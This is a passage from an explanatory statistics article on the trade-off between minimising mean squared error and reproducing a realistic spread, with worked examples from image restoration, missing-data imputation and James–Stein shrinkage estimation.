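For two normal distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so *P*\* is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The MSE of a full match is therefore at least 0.36 + 0.2² = 0.40, and multiplying every prediction by 1.25 achieves this minimum. The previous section's MSE formula gives the same figure when the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.

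The table compares this stretched prediction with a random draw from the conditional distribution and with the outcome of another case, chosen at random without regard to the one being predicted.

| Prediction | Standard deviation | MSE | Average outcome when the prediction is 2 | Correlation with the known measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2 | 1 |
| Best prediction × 1.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 1 |
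| Random draw from the conditional distribution | 1 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.8 |
| Value drawn with no regard to the case | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The real outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the measurement. Each of the last three predictions has exactly the right marginal distribution, including the right share of values beyond any threshold. Their histograms are therefore identical, although their MSE ranges from 0.40 to 2.00. The value drawn without regard to the case has an MSE of 2.00, which is worse than the MSE of 1 from predicting 0 every time. A match with the marginal distribution is therefore weak evidence of a good model. Blau and Michaeli note that a restoration program could achieve perfect perceptual quality by ignoring its input and returning random photographs, and they recommend always reporting a measure of accuracy alongside a measure of realism.

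Stretching the predictions to restore their spread raises the MSE only modestly. At a correlation of *r*, it multiplies the MSE by 2/(1 + *r*), which is an increase of 11% when *r* is 0.8 and a third when *r* is 0.5. In the retuned model of the Glan River, giving the flows the right spread raised the MSE by about 5%. Because the increase is so small, models with very different spreads can have nearly the same MSE, as a later section shows for forecasting models.

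However, the stretched prediction is no longer calibrated. When the best prediction is 1.6, outcomes average 1.6, but the stretched prediction is 2. Every prediction is now 25% too far from the overall mean, and anyone acting on a single case would do better with the original. Stretching also doesn't restore the variation among cases with the same measurement, which all still get the same prediction. The prediction's correlation with the measurement therefore stays at 1 when it should be 0.8.

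Only the random draw from the conditional distribution gets both the spread and this correlation right. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, study this stricter requirement, that the estimates for each degraded image have the right conditional distribution. Meeting it fully gives exactly twice the minimum MSE. In the example, matching the marginal distribution raises the MSE by 0.04 above the minimum, and matching the conditional distribution raises it by 0.36. Which increase is worth accepting depends on whether the later analysis uses only the overall distribution or also the relationships between variables.

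### Realistic pictures can contain invented detail

When a noisy digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, a random draw replaces the grey smudge with a clean 3 or a clean 8, which is the wrong digit half the time. If the squared difference between the two images is 4 units, the smudge always has a squared error of 1 unit, while the draw has an error of 0 or 4, averaging 2. The draw also hides the uncertainty that is visible in the smudge, which matters if the digit belongs to a house number or a dose of medicine.

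Researchers call such details hallucinations. *HalluGen* (2025) defines them as visually plausible but incorrect content and warns that they are dangerous in medical imaging, industrial inspection and satellite imagery. It distinguishes details that contradict the degraded image from details that are consistent with it but wrong. An engineer can catch contradictions by degrading the restored image again and comparing the result with the input, but consistent details pass this test. A perfect random draw would contain only consistent details, because the conditional distribution includes only images that could have produced the input. Better models of what real images look like can therefore prevent contradictions but cannot eliminate invented detail.

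Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, measure uncertainty by entropy power, an information-theoretic measure of spread that equals the variance for a normally distributed quantity. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration task is the entropy power of the original image, given the degraded one. They prove that if the restored images have the same distribution as the originals, given the degraded image, the entropy power of the error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. For normal distributions it is exactly twice, as in the earlier doubling from 0.36 to 0.72. Their lower bound also rises more steeply with perceptual quality when images have more pixels.

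Cohen and colleagues then tested published methods for super-resolution and inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture). No method combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality, and among the best methods, small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. These experiments are less direct than the theorem. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound computed from the covariance of the errors. Covariance, like MSE, depends on the size of the errors, so it is not surprising that they found uncertainty and MSE to be closely related. A wide scatter of errors also does not establish that a picture contains a convincing false object.

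Other researchers try to measure invented detail directly. *Hallucination Score* (2025) describes prompting GPT-4o, a model that accepts text and images, to rate hallucinations in enlarged pictures. The model's ratings differed from people's ratings no more than people's differed from one another, and they captured something that existing image scores missed. *Detail Continuation over a Trustworthy Coarse Scale for Autoregressive Super-Resolution* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 100 images selected for testing hallucinations. Four recent methods scored between 2.93 and 3.31, where a higher score means fewer problems, and the paper's own method came first. Developers are evidently still reducing invented detail, and current methods differ only modestly.

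### Letting the user choose

A radiologist may prefer a blurred scan to a sharp one with invented tissue, while someone enlarging a holiday photograph may accept invented detail to get a sharp picture. Blau and Michaeli had to train a new denoiser for each compromise between low squared error and realistic detail, but several methods from 2025 and 2026 offer a range of compromises from a single trained model.

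Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise after each one. The user multiplies the variance of the fresh noise by a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the process ends at the conditional mean, and at 1 it produces a random draw. A number in between gives the estimates that fraction of the correct conditional variance. For example, 0.25 gives half the correct standard deviation for each degraded image and an MSE 25% above the minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that no method does better under the stricter requirement when the conditional distribution is normal. Real images do not meet that condition, so the evidence for them is experimental.

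Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, aim to match the marginal distribution, the option that adds less squared error. A flow map is a network that learns to jump directly from one noise level to a lower one, and their method has an adjustable lookahead that sets how far it jumps. The shortest lookahead gives the conditional mean, while the longest carries the noisy image all the way to the distribution of clean images without adding noise. For normally distributed data whose components are independent and have equal variance, increasing the lookahead is equivalent to multiplying the conditional mean by a larger factor, as in the stretched prediction, and they prove that the results follow the optimal curve exactly.

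For photographs of animals with 90% of the pixels missing, moving from the shortest to the longest lookahead raised the MSE by roughly half and lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 13.5 to 9.1. FID is a common measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. In a separate denoising test on faces, the variance of the restored images and their realism rose together, with nearly the same relationship at four noise levels. Zilberstein and colleagues caution that the right variance is not enough, since adding random noise to a blurred picture would also restore the variance. Training their method took about ten days on eight processors, compared with four days for a standard model of the same type, and the lookahead setting did not always work as intended when a large block of the picture was missing.

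When a picture is ambiguous, repeated runs of a diffusion model at full noise give different plausible originals, so a user can see which details change from run to run and distrust them. The user can't check a stretched estimate this way because there is only one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, start from the most likely image, which takes much less computation than the conditional mean and is close to it when there is one dominant candidate. They add a chosen amount of noise and use a diffusion model to remove it. More noise moves the result towards a random draw. On 100 photographs of faces, with four kinds of degradation, this method gave better compromises than that of Wang and colleagues.

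Zhang and colleagues also found cases with no trade-off between squared error and realism. On everyday photographs with little noise, they compared the most likely image with the result of adding a large amount of noise to it and then removing that noise. In enlarging pictures by a factor of four, the extra step produced the expected trade-off, raising the MSE by roughly 13% and improving the FID from 108 to 87. In filling in pixels after half had been removed at random, it raised the MSE by roughly 24% and also worsened the FID, from 61 to 92. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a trade-off to the low noise, which leaves few plausible originals, so accuracy and realism mostly go together. Zilberstein and colleagues likewise found that their setting changed the results very little when the noise was light and a great deal when it was heavy.

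## Filling in missing data

Surveys and medical databases almost always have gaps, and most statistical software needs a complete table. Like someone restoring a picture, an analyst filling the gaps must choose between values with the lowest squared error and values with the right distribution. The consequences are easier to measure for tables than for pictures, because analysts compute averages, correlations and regression slopes from the completed table, and in a simulation they can compare these with the true ones.

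### Two ways to fill a gap

Van Buuren compares two procedures for filling in missing values of an outcome, *y*. In both, the analyst fits a regression of *y* on the other columns, using the rows where *y* is present, and then uses it to predict *y* in the rows where it is missing. With "predict", also called regression imputation, the analyst enters the prediction. With "draw", also called stochastic imputation, the analyst first adds random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the residual variance, which is roughly the average squared distance between the recorded outcomes and the regression's predictions.

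Van Buuren tried both on artificial data from two populations, in which *y* depends on two predictors, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and on noise. The signal R², the share of the variance of *y* that the predictors explain, was nominally 0.8 in one population and 0.2 in the other. Each sample had 1,000 rows. Van Buuren deleted half of the outcomes, filled them in, analysed the completed sample and averaged the results over 200 repetitions. The table shows the results for the weak signal, with outcomes deleted at random.

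| | True | Predict | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of *y* | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share above the true 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation of *y* with *x*₁ | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Share of variance explained | 26% | 41% | 26% |
| Slope of *y* on *x*₁, with *x*₂ held fixed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slope of *x*₁ on *y*, with *x*₂ held fixed | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
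| MSE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The figure of 0.82 can be calculated by hand. In van Buuren's script, *y* is 0.4*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ plus noise with a variance of 0.8. The predictors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so the predictable part of *y* has a variance of 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.28. The total variance of *y* is therefore 1.08, which is why the predictors explain 26% of it and not the nominal 20%. After "predict", the observed half of the column has a variance of 1.08 and the imputed half has a variance of 0.28. Both halves have the same mean, so the variance of the whole column is the average of the two, 0.68, and its standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.82.

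The completed column looks better than the filled-in values alone, because half of it is recorded data. The filled-in values have a standard deviation of 0.53, and only about 0.6% of them exceed the threshold that 10% of true outcomes exceed. The recorded data also lowers the MSE in the table, because the script averages the squared error over all 1,000 rows, and the 500 recorded rows have no error. On the missing values alone, the MSE is 0.80 for "predict", which equals the noise variance, and 1.60 for "draw", twice as much, as the previous section derived.

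"Predict" preserves the mean of *y* and the slope of *y* on *x*₁. The filled-in points lie exactly on the surface that the regression fitted to the recorded points, so adding them does not change its slope. An analyst who wanted only that slope would get the right answer, although the software would overstate its precision because half of the points fit perfectly. The slope of *x*₁ on *y* comes out more than 70% too high because its denominator is the variance of *y*, which "Predict" makes too small.

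In *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?*, Grzesiak, Muller and colleagues (2025) give an example in which regression imputation produces a worse slope estimate than discarding the incomplete rows. They simulated 5,000 rows with two variables and deleted about half of the values of one. The true slope of the intact variable on the other was 1. The estimated slope was about 1.5 after regression imputation, 1.01 after imputation with random draws, and 1.03 after discarding the incomplete rows. Regression imputation still had a lower RMSE than the random draws, 0.60 against 0.84.

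"Predict" removes much less variability when the signal is strong. In van Buuren's strong-signal population, it lowered the standard deviation only from 1.15 to 1.11 and the share above the 90th percentile from 10% to 9.1%. The effect also depends on where the gaps are. When van Buuren made outcomes with a high *x*₁ more likely to be missing, "predict" left only 3.9% of the weak-signal outcomes above the threshold, because more of the gaps were in rows where outcomes tended to be high. "Draw" still gave 10.1%.

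Adding noise cannot correct for a sample that misrepresents the missing people, however. If tall people are more reluctant to report their height than shorter people of the same age and sex, both procedures will fill in heights that are too low on average. Most guarantees for imputation assume that data are "missing at random", which means that, given the recorded information, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) points out that nobody can test this assumption from the data alone.

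### Why stretching the predictions is not enough

Multiplying predictions by a constant restores their spread with much less squared error than random draws, as shown in the previous section. In the weak-signal example, multiplying each prediction by 1.96 gives the filled-in values the correct standard deviation of 1.04, with an MSE of about 1.06, compared with 1.60 for random draws. Scaling is still usually a worse choice than random draws for a table that other people will analyse.

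But multiplying the predictions by a constant does not change their correlation with *x*₁, which stays at 0.94, while the true outcomes have a correlation of 0.48. In the completed column, the correlation is 0.71, further from the truth than the 0.60 that van Buuren found for ordinary predictions, because the filled-in half now varies more and has more influence on the result. Stretching also nearly doubles the slope in that half, so the slope of *y* on *x*₁, which "predict" had left intact, rises from 0.40 to 0.59. Random noise avoids both problems because it is unrelated to *x*₁, so it raises the variance of *y* without changing its covariance with the predictors.

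### Three popular packages

Van Buuren also tested three widely used packages on the same data. The first, missForest, predicts each column from the others with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The second, softImpute, approximates the table with a small number of patterns and fills in the missing values from that approximation. The third, mice, goes through the columns in turn and draws values at random. Van Buuren co-wrote mice, but the script is public and the results agree with the theory.

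When the signal was weak and the gaps were at random places, missForest behaved much like "predict". The standard deviation was 0.87, only 5.7% of values exceeded the threshold, and the correlation with *x*₁ was 0.57. Mice matched the true values of all three statistics, yet its MSE was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for missForest. Choosing the method with the lower MSE would therefore mean choosing the one that reproduces these statistics less well.

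SoftImpute had the opposite problem. Its completed column had a standard deviation of 1.73, far above the true 1.04, and 17.7% of the values exceeded the threshold. On the missing values alone, its MSE was about 5.6, roughly five times the MSE from filling every gap with the overall mean. Van Buuren ran the packages with their default settings, so these results may reflect softImpute's defaults more than the method. With the strong signal, softImpute had the correct standard deviation of 1.15 and exactly 10% of values above the threshold, but its correlation with *x*₁ was 0.91 instead of 0.87. Stretched predictions also have the correct spread but too high a correlation, which a histogram would not reveal.

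Van Buuren had already made the general argument in a textbook section titled *Imputation is not prediction*. Imputation methods are usually judged by how closely they recover deleted values. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, regression imputation did better on this test, with an RMSE of 0.725 against 1.025 for random draws. However, it gives a biased slope and confidence intervals that are too short. The second RMSE is √2 times the first, as expected when the MSE doubles.

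Yes-or-no answers are a harder case because predictions may not even preserve the mean. In *Missing data*, Salfrán, Jordan and Spiess (2016) compare two rules for filling in such answers. Suppose 70% of people would answer yes and a random 40% of the answers are missing. Entering the majority answer in every gap is wrong 30% of the time, so the MSE is 0.30. Copying a randomly chosen recorded answer into each gap is wrong whenever the copied answer differs from the true one, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so the MSE is 0.42. The majority rule has the lower MSE, but 82% of the answers in its completed table are yes, instead of 70%.

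### Multiple imputation

A table completed by "draw" has the right spread, but standard software treats the filled-in values as if someone had measured them. It therefore reports standard errors that are too small, and researchers see effects that are not there more often than they should. In the late 1970s the statistician Donald Rubin proposed multiple imputation as a remedy. The analyst repeats the random draws to make several completed tables, usually between 5 and 20, and runs the same analysis on each. The final estimate is the average of the separate estimates. As Salfrán and colleagues explain, its variance is

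*W* + (1 + 1/*M*)*B*

Here *M* is the number of tables, *W* is the average variance the software reports, and *B* is the variance of the estimates across tables. Suppose five completed survey tables give mean heights of 168, 169, 169, 169 and 170 cm, and the software reports a variance of 1 for each mean. Then *W* is 1, *B* is 0.5, and the total variance is 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.6. The standard error rises from 1 cm to about 1.26 cm because the analyst is uncertain about the missing heights.

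The analyst has to average the results of the analyses, not the filled-in values. The average of many draws for the same gap is close to the conditional mean, so filling the gaps with averaged draws would again give the data too little spread.

The regression used to make the draws is itself an estimate, so in small samples a careful method also varies the regression between tables, for example by refitting it to a random resample of the rows. Näf (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, warns that Rubin's formula still tends to understate the uncertainty with flexible methods such as those based on decision trees. Näf instead resamples the whole incomplete table 30 times, fills the gaps afresh each time, and bases a confidence interval on how much the final estimates vary. Little theory supports this approach for flexible methods, but it did well in a deliberately difficult simulation.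 With 2,000 rows, the 95% intervals from three methods that draw values contained the true answer about as often as they should. Intervals from nearest-neighbour imputation, which fills each gap with an average from similar rows, contained it less than half the time because the estimates were too biased.

### When the aim is to predict something else

A hospital that wants to predict which patients will recover may not need the filled-in blood tests to vary realistically. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues prove in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) that with almost any way of filling the gaps, including crude ones, a sufficiently flexible model trained on the completed data approaches the lowest possible MSE for the outcome as the amount of data grows. This holds whatever the reason for the gaps.

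The model can do this because it can learn to recognise filled-in values. If every missing blood pressure becomes 0, the model can apply a separate rule to patients with a blood pressure of 0. It can also recognise less obvious values. In a table with three columns, complete rows are scattered through three-dimensional space, rows with one gap lie on a surface once the gap is filled, and rows with two gaps lie on a curve. The surfaces for different gaps usually cross only along lines, so the model can almost always identify which value was missing. Someone studying the population needs filled-in values that blend in, but Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that they should be as conspicuous as possible when the aim is prediction.

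Both results assume unlimited data. With less data, the best rule may be hard to learn because it can contain sudden jumps. Suppose a patient's risk is the square of a blood measurement with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Patients who measure close to 0 have a risk close to 0, but patients with no measurement have an average risk of 1. If the analyst fills each gap with the mean of 0, the best model has to predict a risk of 1 at exactly 0 and a risk close to 0 just on either side. Le Morvan and colleagues show that such jumps are common even when the analyst fills every gap with the exact conditional mean.

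Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much accurate filling improves predictions. They deleted 20% or 50% of the input values at random from 19 data sets, then combined four ways of filling the gaps with three kinds of prediction model. When the R² of the filled-in values rose, the R² of the predictions typically rose by a tenth as much or less. For XGBoost, a method based on decision trees and the strongest of the three models, a rise of 0.3 in the first raised the second by only about 0.0075. Adding columns that marked which values had been missing further reduced the benefit of accurate filling. These columns also improved the predictions, even though the gaps were random and held no information about the outcome.

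Accurate filling was more useful for a basic neural network, and its benefits were more reliable when the outcome was a linear function of the inputs. Le Morvan and Varoquaux did not test whether random draws lead to better predictions than fixed values. The objection to van Buuren's argument is still right that someone who only wants to predict another variable doesn't need realistic filled-in values. But that is a poor reason to choose methods by RMSE, because a lower RMSE also did little to improve the predictions.

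*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages of Producing Clinical Prediction Models* (2025) reports that regression imputation works well for developing medical prediction models, provided that the outcome is not used to fill in the predictors. Random draws, however, must take the outcome into account. If regression predicts a missing blood test result partly from the patient's recovery, the filled-in results follow recovery too closely, which is how the slope in the example from Grzesiak and colleagues rose from 1 to 1.5. If a random draw ignores recovery, the filled-in results lack part of the real relationship between the two, and the estimated link is too weak.

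### Scoring imputations without RMSE

Grzesiak and colleagues list 22 earlier benchmarks of imputation methods. Seventeen used RMSE or a similar case-by-case error, and only one compared whole distributions. Some researchers who want realistic values still judge methods by RMSE. Grzesiak and colleagues note that the paper introducing GAIN, a widely cited neural-network method, gives theoretical support for GAIN's ability to recover the true distribution, but then argues that GAIN outperforms other methods because its RMSE is lower. In an example from *Missing Data Imputation under Manifold Hypothesis* (2026), missForest has a lower RMSE than the paper's own method (1.57 against 1.85), although many of missForest's values are clearly in the wrong place.

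Besides the usual errors, *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) lists distances between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, and performance in a later task as ways to evaluate imputation. Testing on a poorly chosen task can mislead. In the two-variable example from Grzesiak and colleagues, the regression in the opposite direction would have shown almost no difference between predictions and random draws.

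Grzesiak and colleagues use the energy distance, and *Emputation* (2026), which proposes a new neural method, reports it alongside RMSE. The energy distance between two collections of values is twice the average gap between a value in the first and a value in the second, minus the average gaps within the first and within the second. In the twelve-person survey, the women who left their height blank measured 156, 162 and 168 cm, and the analyst who used averages entered 162 cm for all three. The average gap between the true and filled-in heights is 4 cm. The average gap within the true heights is 5.33 cm, counting the zero gap between each height and itself, and within the filled-in heights it is 0. The energy distance is 8 − 5.33 − 0 = 2.67. If the filled-in heights were 156, 162 and 168 cm, it would be 0, whichever woman received which height.

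For tables with several columns, the gap is the ordinary geometric distance between whole rows, so false correlations also affect the score. For example, it would penalise the stretched predictions even though their histogram is right.

When data are really missing, imputed values can't be compared with the true ones. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) proposes the energy-I-Score, for which the analyst hides some recorded values and has each method fill them in several times. The score rewards draws that are close to the hidden value, but it also gives credit for variation among the draws, which a method that always enters the same number doesn't receive. The paper proves that values drawn from the true conditional distribution get the best score on average, under an assumption about why data are missing. *Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model* (2025) develops a similar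 score and explains that it favours draws with the correct variance.

Grzesiak and colleagues ranked 73 methods in this way, using the energy distance for artificial gaps and the energy-I-Score for real ones. Versions of mice did best in both settings. On numerical data with artificial gaps, a version that uses decision trees to draw values had a median rank of 4 out of 70, while GAIN and several other neural-network methods did poorly.

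Some results did not fit this pattern. MissForest did very well on numerical data despite making fixed predictions, and one scikit-learn method did worse when it drew values than when it predicted them. Random noise does not make up for a poor model, and fixed predictions do little harm when the other columns predict the missing values well. The benchmark also left at least 70% of each table intact, which limits how much any method can distort it. Grzesiak and colleagues add that missForest benefited because they put all columns on a common scale.

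MissForest did much worse in Näf's test on the lower tail of a distribution. The test used 5,000 rows, with gaps that depended on the other columns in a complicated way, to estimate the value below which 10% of cases lie. The correct answer was 0.1, and ignoring the incomplete rows would have given about 0.106. MissForest and nearest-neighbour imputation were both further off than that, while three versions of mice that draw imputed values at random came close to 0.1. MissForest and nearest-neighbour imputation also ranked last on the energy-I-Score, which an analyst can compute without knowing the missing values.

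## Estimating many quantities at once

Analysts can usually measure the performance of schools, hospitals and athletes, unlike the missing values in a table, but the measurements are noisy. A hospital's death rate, for example, depends partly on luck. Statisticians can lower the MSE of such measurements by shrinkage, which pulls them towards a common value, but the shrunken values vary less from one another than the true values do.

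### Estimating a variance

Shrinkage can lower the MSE even for a single quantity, but it makes the estimate too low on average. Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate the variance of a normal distribution from *n* readings. The textbook method adds up the squared distances of the readings from their average and divides the sum by *n* − 1. Over many repetitions, these estimates average to the true variance, so statisticians call them unbiased. Dividing by a larger number makes every estimate smaller, which lowers their average but also makes them vary less from one set of readings to the next.

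The MSE equals the variance of the estimates plus the square of their average error. If the true variance is 1 and the divisor is *a*,

MSE = 2(*n* − 1)/*a*² + ((*n* − 1)/*a* − 1)²

This is lowest when *a* is *n* + 1. The table shows the result for five readings.

| Divisor | Average estimate | Variance of the estimates | Squared average error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* − 1 = 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
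| *n* = 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| *n* + 1 = 6 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

A laboratory that chose its divisor by MSE would therefore underestimate the variance by a third on average. For a single estimate, that bias may be worth accepting for the lower MSE. But suppose 20 laboratories each take five readings with the same type of instrument, and someone averages their estimates. Averaging cancels most of the random error but doesn't reduce the bias. The average then has an MSE of 0.025 with the divisor *n* − 1 and 0.12 with *n* + 1. The unbiased divisor, *n* − 1, gives the lower MSE once there are at least three laboratories.

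Shinozaki reports that dividing by *n* + 1 is the best of all rules that give consistent answers when someone changes the units or the zero point of the readings. But Charles Stein proved in 1964 that sometimes shrinking the estimate further does better still. Shrinking also helps when the distribution is not normal. Dudley (2013), in *Inadmissibility of the sample variance*, presents Yatracos's result that multiplying the unbiased estimate by (*n* + 2)(*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is 0.93 for five readings, always lowers its MSE if the distribution's tails are not too heavy.

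### Raw scores vary too much and shrunken ones too little

Suppose an education ministry has a test score for each of several thousand schools. True school quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score is the school's quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1, so the scores have variance 2.

Half of that variance is noise. So a school that scores 2 has, on average, a true quality of 1 and 1 point of good luck. The conditional mean of true quality is half the score, so halving every score gives the lowest MSE.

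| Estimate | Variance | Share above the true top-10% threshold | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Raw score | 2 | 18% | 1.00 |
| Raw score × 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.50 |
| Raw score × 0.707 | 1 | 10% | 0.59 |

If the ministry counted excellent schools by their raw scores, it would find almost twice as many as there are. If it used the shrunken scores, it would find about a third as many as there are. Multiplying the raw scores by 0.707, the square root of 0.5, gives exactly the right share. The MSE is then 17% above the minimum, which matches the formula for the increase in MSE from restoring the spread, but it is still far below that of the raw scores.

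The astronomer Arthur Eddington described the problem in 1940. He had earlier supplied a formula for correcting noisy measurements of stellar parallax, from which astronomers calculate distances. *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025) quotes his complaint that the formula "is not infrequently employed in an illegitimate way". Astronomers were plotting the corrected values and treating the plot as a better estimate of the true distribution. Eddington pointed out that the corrected values understate the spread as much as the raw values overstate it. In the school example, the raw variance is twice the true variance and the shrunken variance is half of it. Jaffe and colleagues add that astronomers still often make this mistake.

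### Stein's paradox

The ministry could halve the scores because it knew how much true quality varies. Usually nobody knows this in advance, but it can be estimated from the scores. If they have a variance of 2 and the noise has a variance of 1, true quality must account for the remaining 1. Estimating the amount of shrinkage from the data is called empirical Bayes.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, reached a similar method without assuming that the true values follow any distribution. Suppose someone measures several fixed quantities, each with independent normal noise of variance 1, and wants the lowest total squared error. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate of its quantity. Stein proved that with three or more quantities, some other method is at least as good for all possible true values and better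 for some, but that no such method exists for one or two.

In 1961 Stein and his student Willard James published a simple one in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*. If there are *N* measurements *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and *S* is the sum of their squares, the James–Stein estimate of each quantity is

(1 − (*N* − 2)/*S*) × *zᵢ*

For example, ten measurements whose squares add up to 20 give a multiplier of 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. With thousands of schools, *S* would be close to 2*N*, so the multiplier would be close to the ideal 0.5.

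Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof that this beats the raw measurements. The total squared error of any set of estimates depends on how far they are from the measurements, which is easy to calculate, and on how strongly they move together with the noise. For normal noise, the strength of that link equals the average rate at which each estimate changes with its own measurement. That rate doesn't involve the unknown true values. Working it out for the James–Stein formula gives an expected total error of

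*N* − E[(*N* − 2)²/*S*]

The raw measurements have an expected total error of *N*. The subtracted term is always positive, so the James–Stein estimates have a lower expected total error whatever the true values are. If every true value is 0, their expected total error is 2, however many quantities there are. If the true values are far from 0, *S* is very large and the improvement is tiny.

Stein's result is called a paradox because the quantities need not be related. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein’s Paradox*, discuss estimating the batting averages of 18 baseball players together with the proportion of cars in Chicago that are foreign. Shrinking the 19 proportions towards their overall average still lowers the expected total error. Suppose 40% of the sampled cars are foreign. The average of the 19 proportions is about 27%, so the estimate for foreign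 cars falls below 40%. If the investigator had recorded domestic cars instead, the estimate would have fallen below 60%. The two estimates add up to less than 100%, although each belongs to a set with a lower expected total error than the raw proportions.

The result is less paradoxical than it seems because the guarantee covers only the total squared error. The estimate of the cars, or of any particular player, may not improve. Vassend and colleagues also explain the gain by distinguishing two regression lines. In the school example, schools with a true quality of 2 score 2 on average, but schools that score 2 have an average quality of 1. Using each score as the estimate of quality follows the line that predicts scores from quality. Estimating quality from scores requires the other line, which the James–Stein formula estimates from the data. With only two quantities, both lines run through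 the same two points, so there is nothing to gain.

Estimates of unusual quantities lose the most accuracy. Efron's chapter reports 1,000 simulations with ten quantities, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth equal to 4. The James–Stein estimates lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and were better for each of the nine, but they raised the error for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04.

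### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known demonstration uses batting averages, the number of hits divided by the number of attempts. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict each player's average over the rest of the season, which for most meant several hundred more attempts.

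They first transformed the averages so that the noise had a variance of about 1. On that scale, the method kept only 21% of each player's distance from the group average and treated the rest as luck. The total squared error fell from 17.56 for the raw averages to 5.01 for the shrunken predictions, which were closer for 15 of the 18 players.

The shrunken predictions were less spread out than the averages they were meant to predict. The early averages had a standard deviation of 0.068 and the later ones 0.037. The later averages also include some luck, and removing it leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.027. The shrunken predictions had a standard deviation of 0.014, about half of that. Six players batted above .300 in the early games and three did so over the rest of the season, but the highest shrunken prediction was .290.

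That prediction was for Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He had started at .400 and went on to bat .346. They therefore tried a compromise that limits how far a prediction can move from the player's own record. One version predicted .334 for Clemente and had a lower total error than full shrinkage. A version with a tighter limit predicted .351, but its total error was higher than full shrinkage's. Such limits keep predictions close to extreme records, whether those records reflect ability or luck. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then batted .316, and both limited versions gave a worse prediction for him than full shrinkage did.

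### Choosing estimates with the right spread

Eddington gave a warning but did not offer a better set of estimates for individual stars. Louis (1984) and Ghosh (1992) worked one out, and *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011), a thesis on disease rates, sets out their results. Louis proved for normal distributions, and Ghosh for distributions in general, that the conditional means always vary less than the true values are expected to, given the data, unless the data reveal the differences between the true values exactly. This resembles the law of total variance, but it holds for each set of data, not just on average over many.

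They then looked for the estimates with the lowest squared error among those with the right mean and variance. The answer, known as constrained Bayes, is to move every conditional mean away from the group average by the factor

√(1 + average conditional variance / variance of the conditional means)

In the school example, both variances are 0.5, so the factor is √2, or 1.41. Multiplying the halved scores by 1.41 gives the 0.707 in the table.

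For the baseball players, the method keeps about 46% of each player's distance from the average, instead of 21%. The total squared error rises from 5.01 to about 6.4, still far below 17.56. Clemente's prediction rises to .325, and three players now have predictions above .300, the same number as in reality. The predicted three are Clemente, Frank Robinson and Frank Howard, who had the best early records, but the three who actually hit above .300 were Clemente, Munson and George Scott. Correcting the spread gives the right number of star hitters but adds no information about who they are.

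Jaffe and colleagues prove that constrained Bayes never has a higher MSE than unbiased measurements of the same quantities. It is therefore a better option for someone who prefers raw scores because shrunken ones vary too little, at least if the model of the noise is right.

Matching the variance may not be enough if the true values are skewed or fall into clusters. Jaffe and colleagues show this with an experiment on marketing e-mails, where they estimate how much an e-mail changes the odds that customers of a given type visit a website. The shrunken estimates are positive for almost every type of customer, so a manager would conclude that the e-mails nearly always help. A separate estimate of the whole distribution indicates two groups, one in which the e-mails clearly help and another in which the effects are scattered around zero. Matching the variance brings back some negative estimates,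 but to recover the two groups, Jaffe and colleagues require the estimates to match the whole estimated distribution. They assign each type of customer a value using optimal transport, the mathematics behind the Wasserstein-2 distance.

They compared the methods on 2,500 simulated points in a plane, drawn from two overlapping clusters. The last column of the table gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the true distribution, so lower is better.

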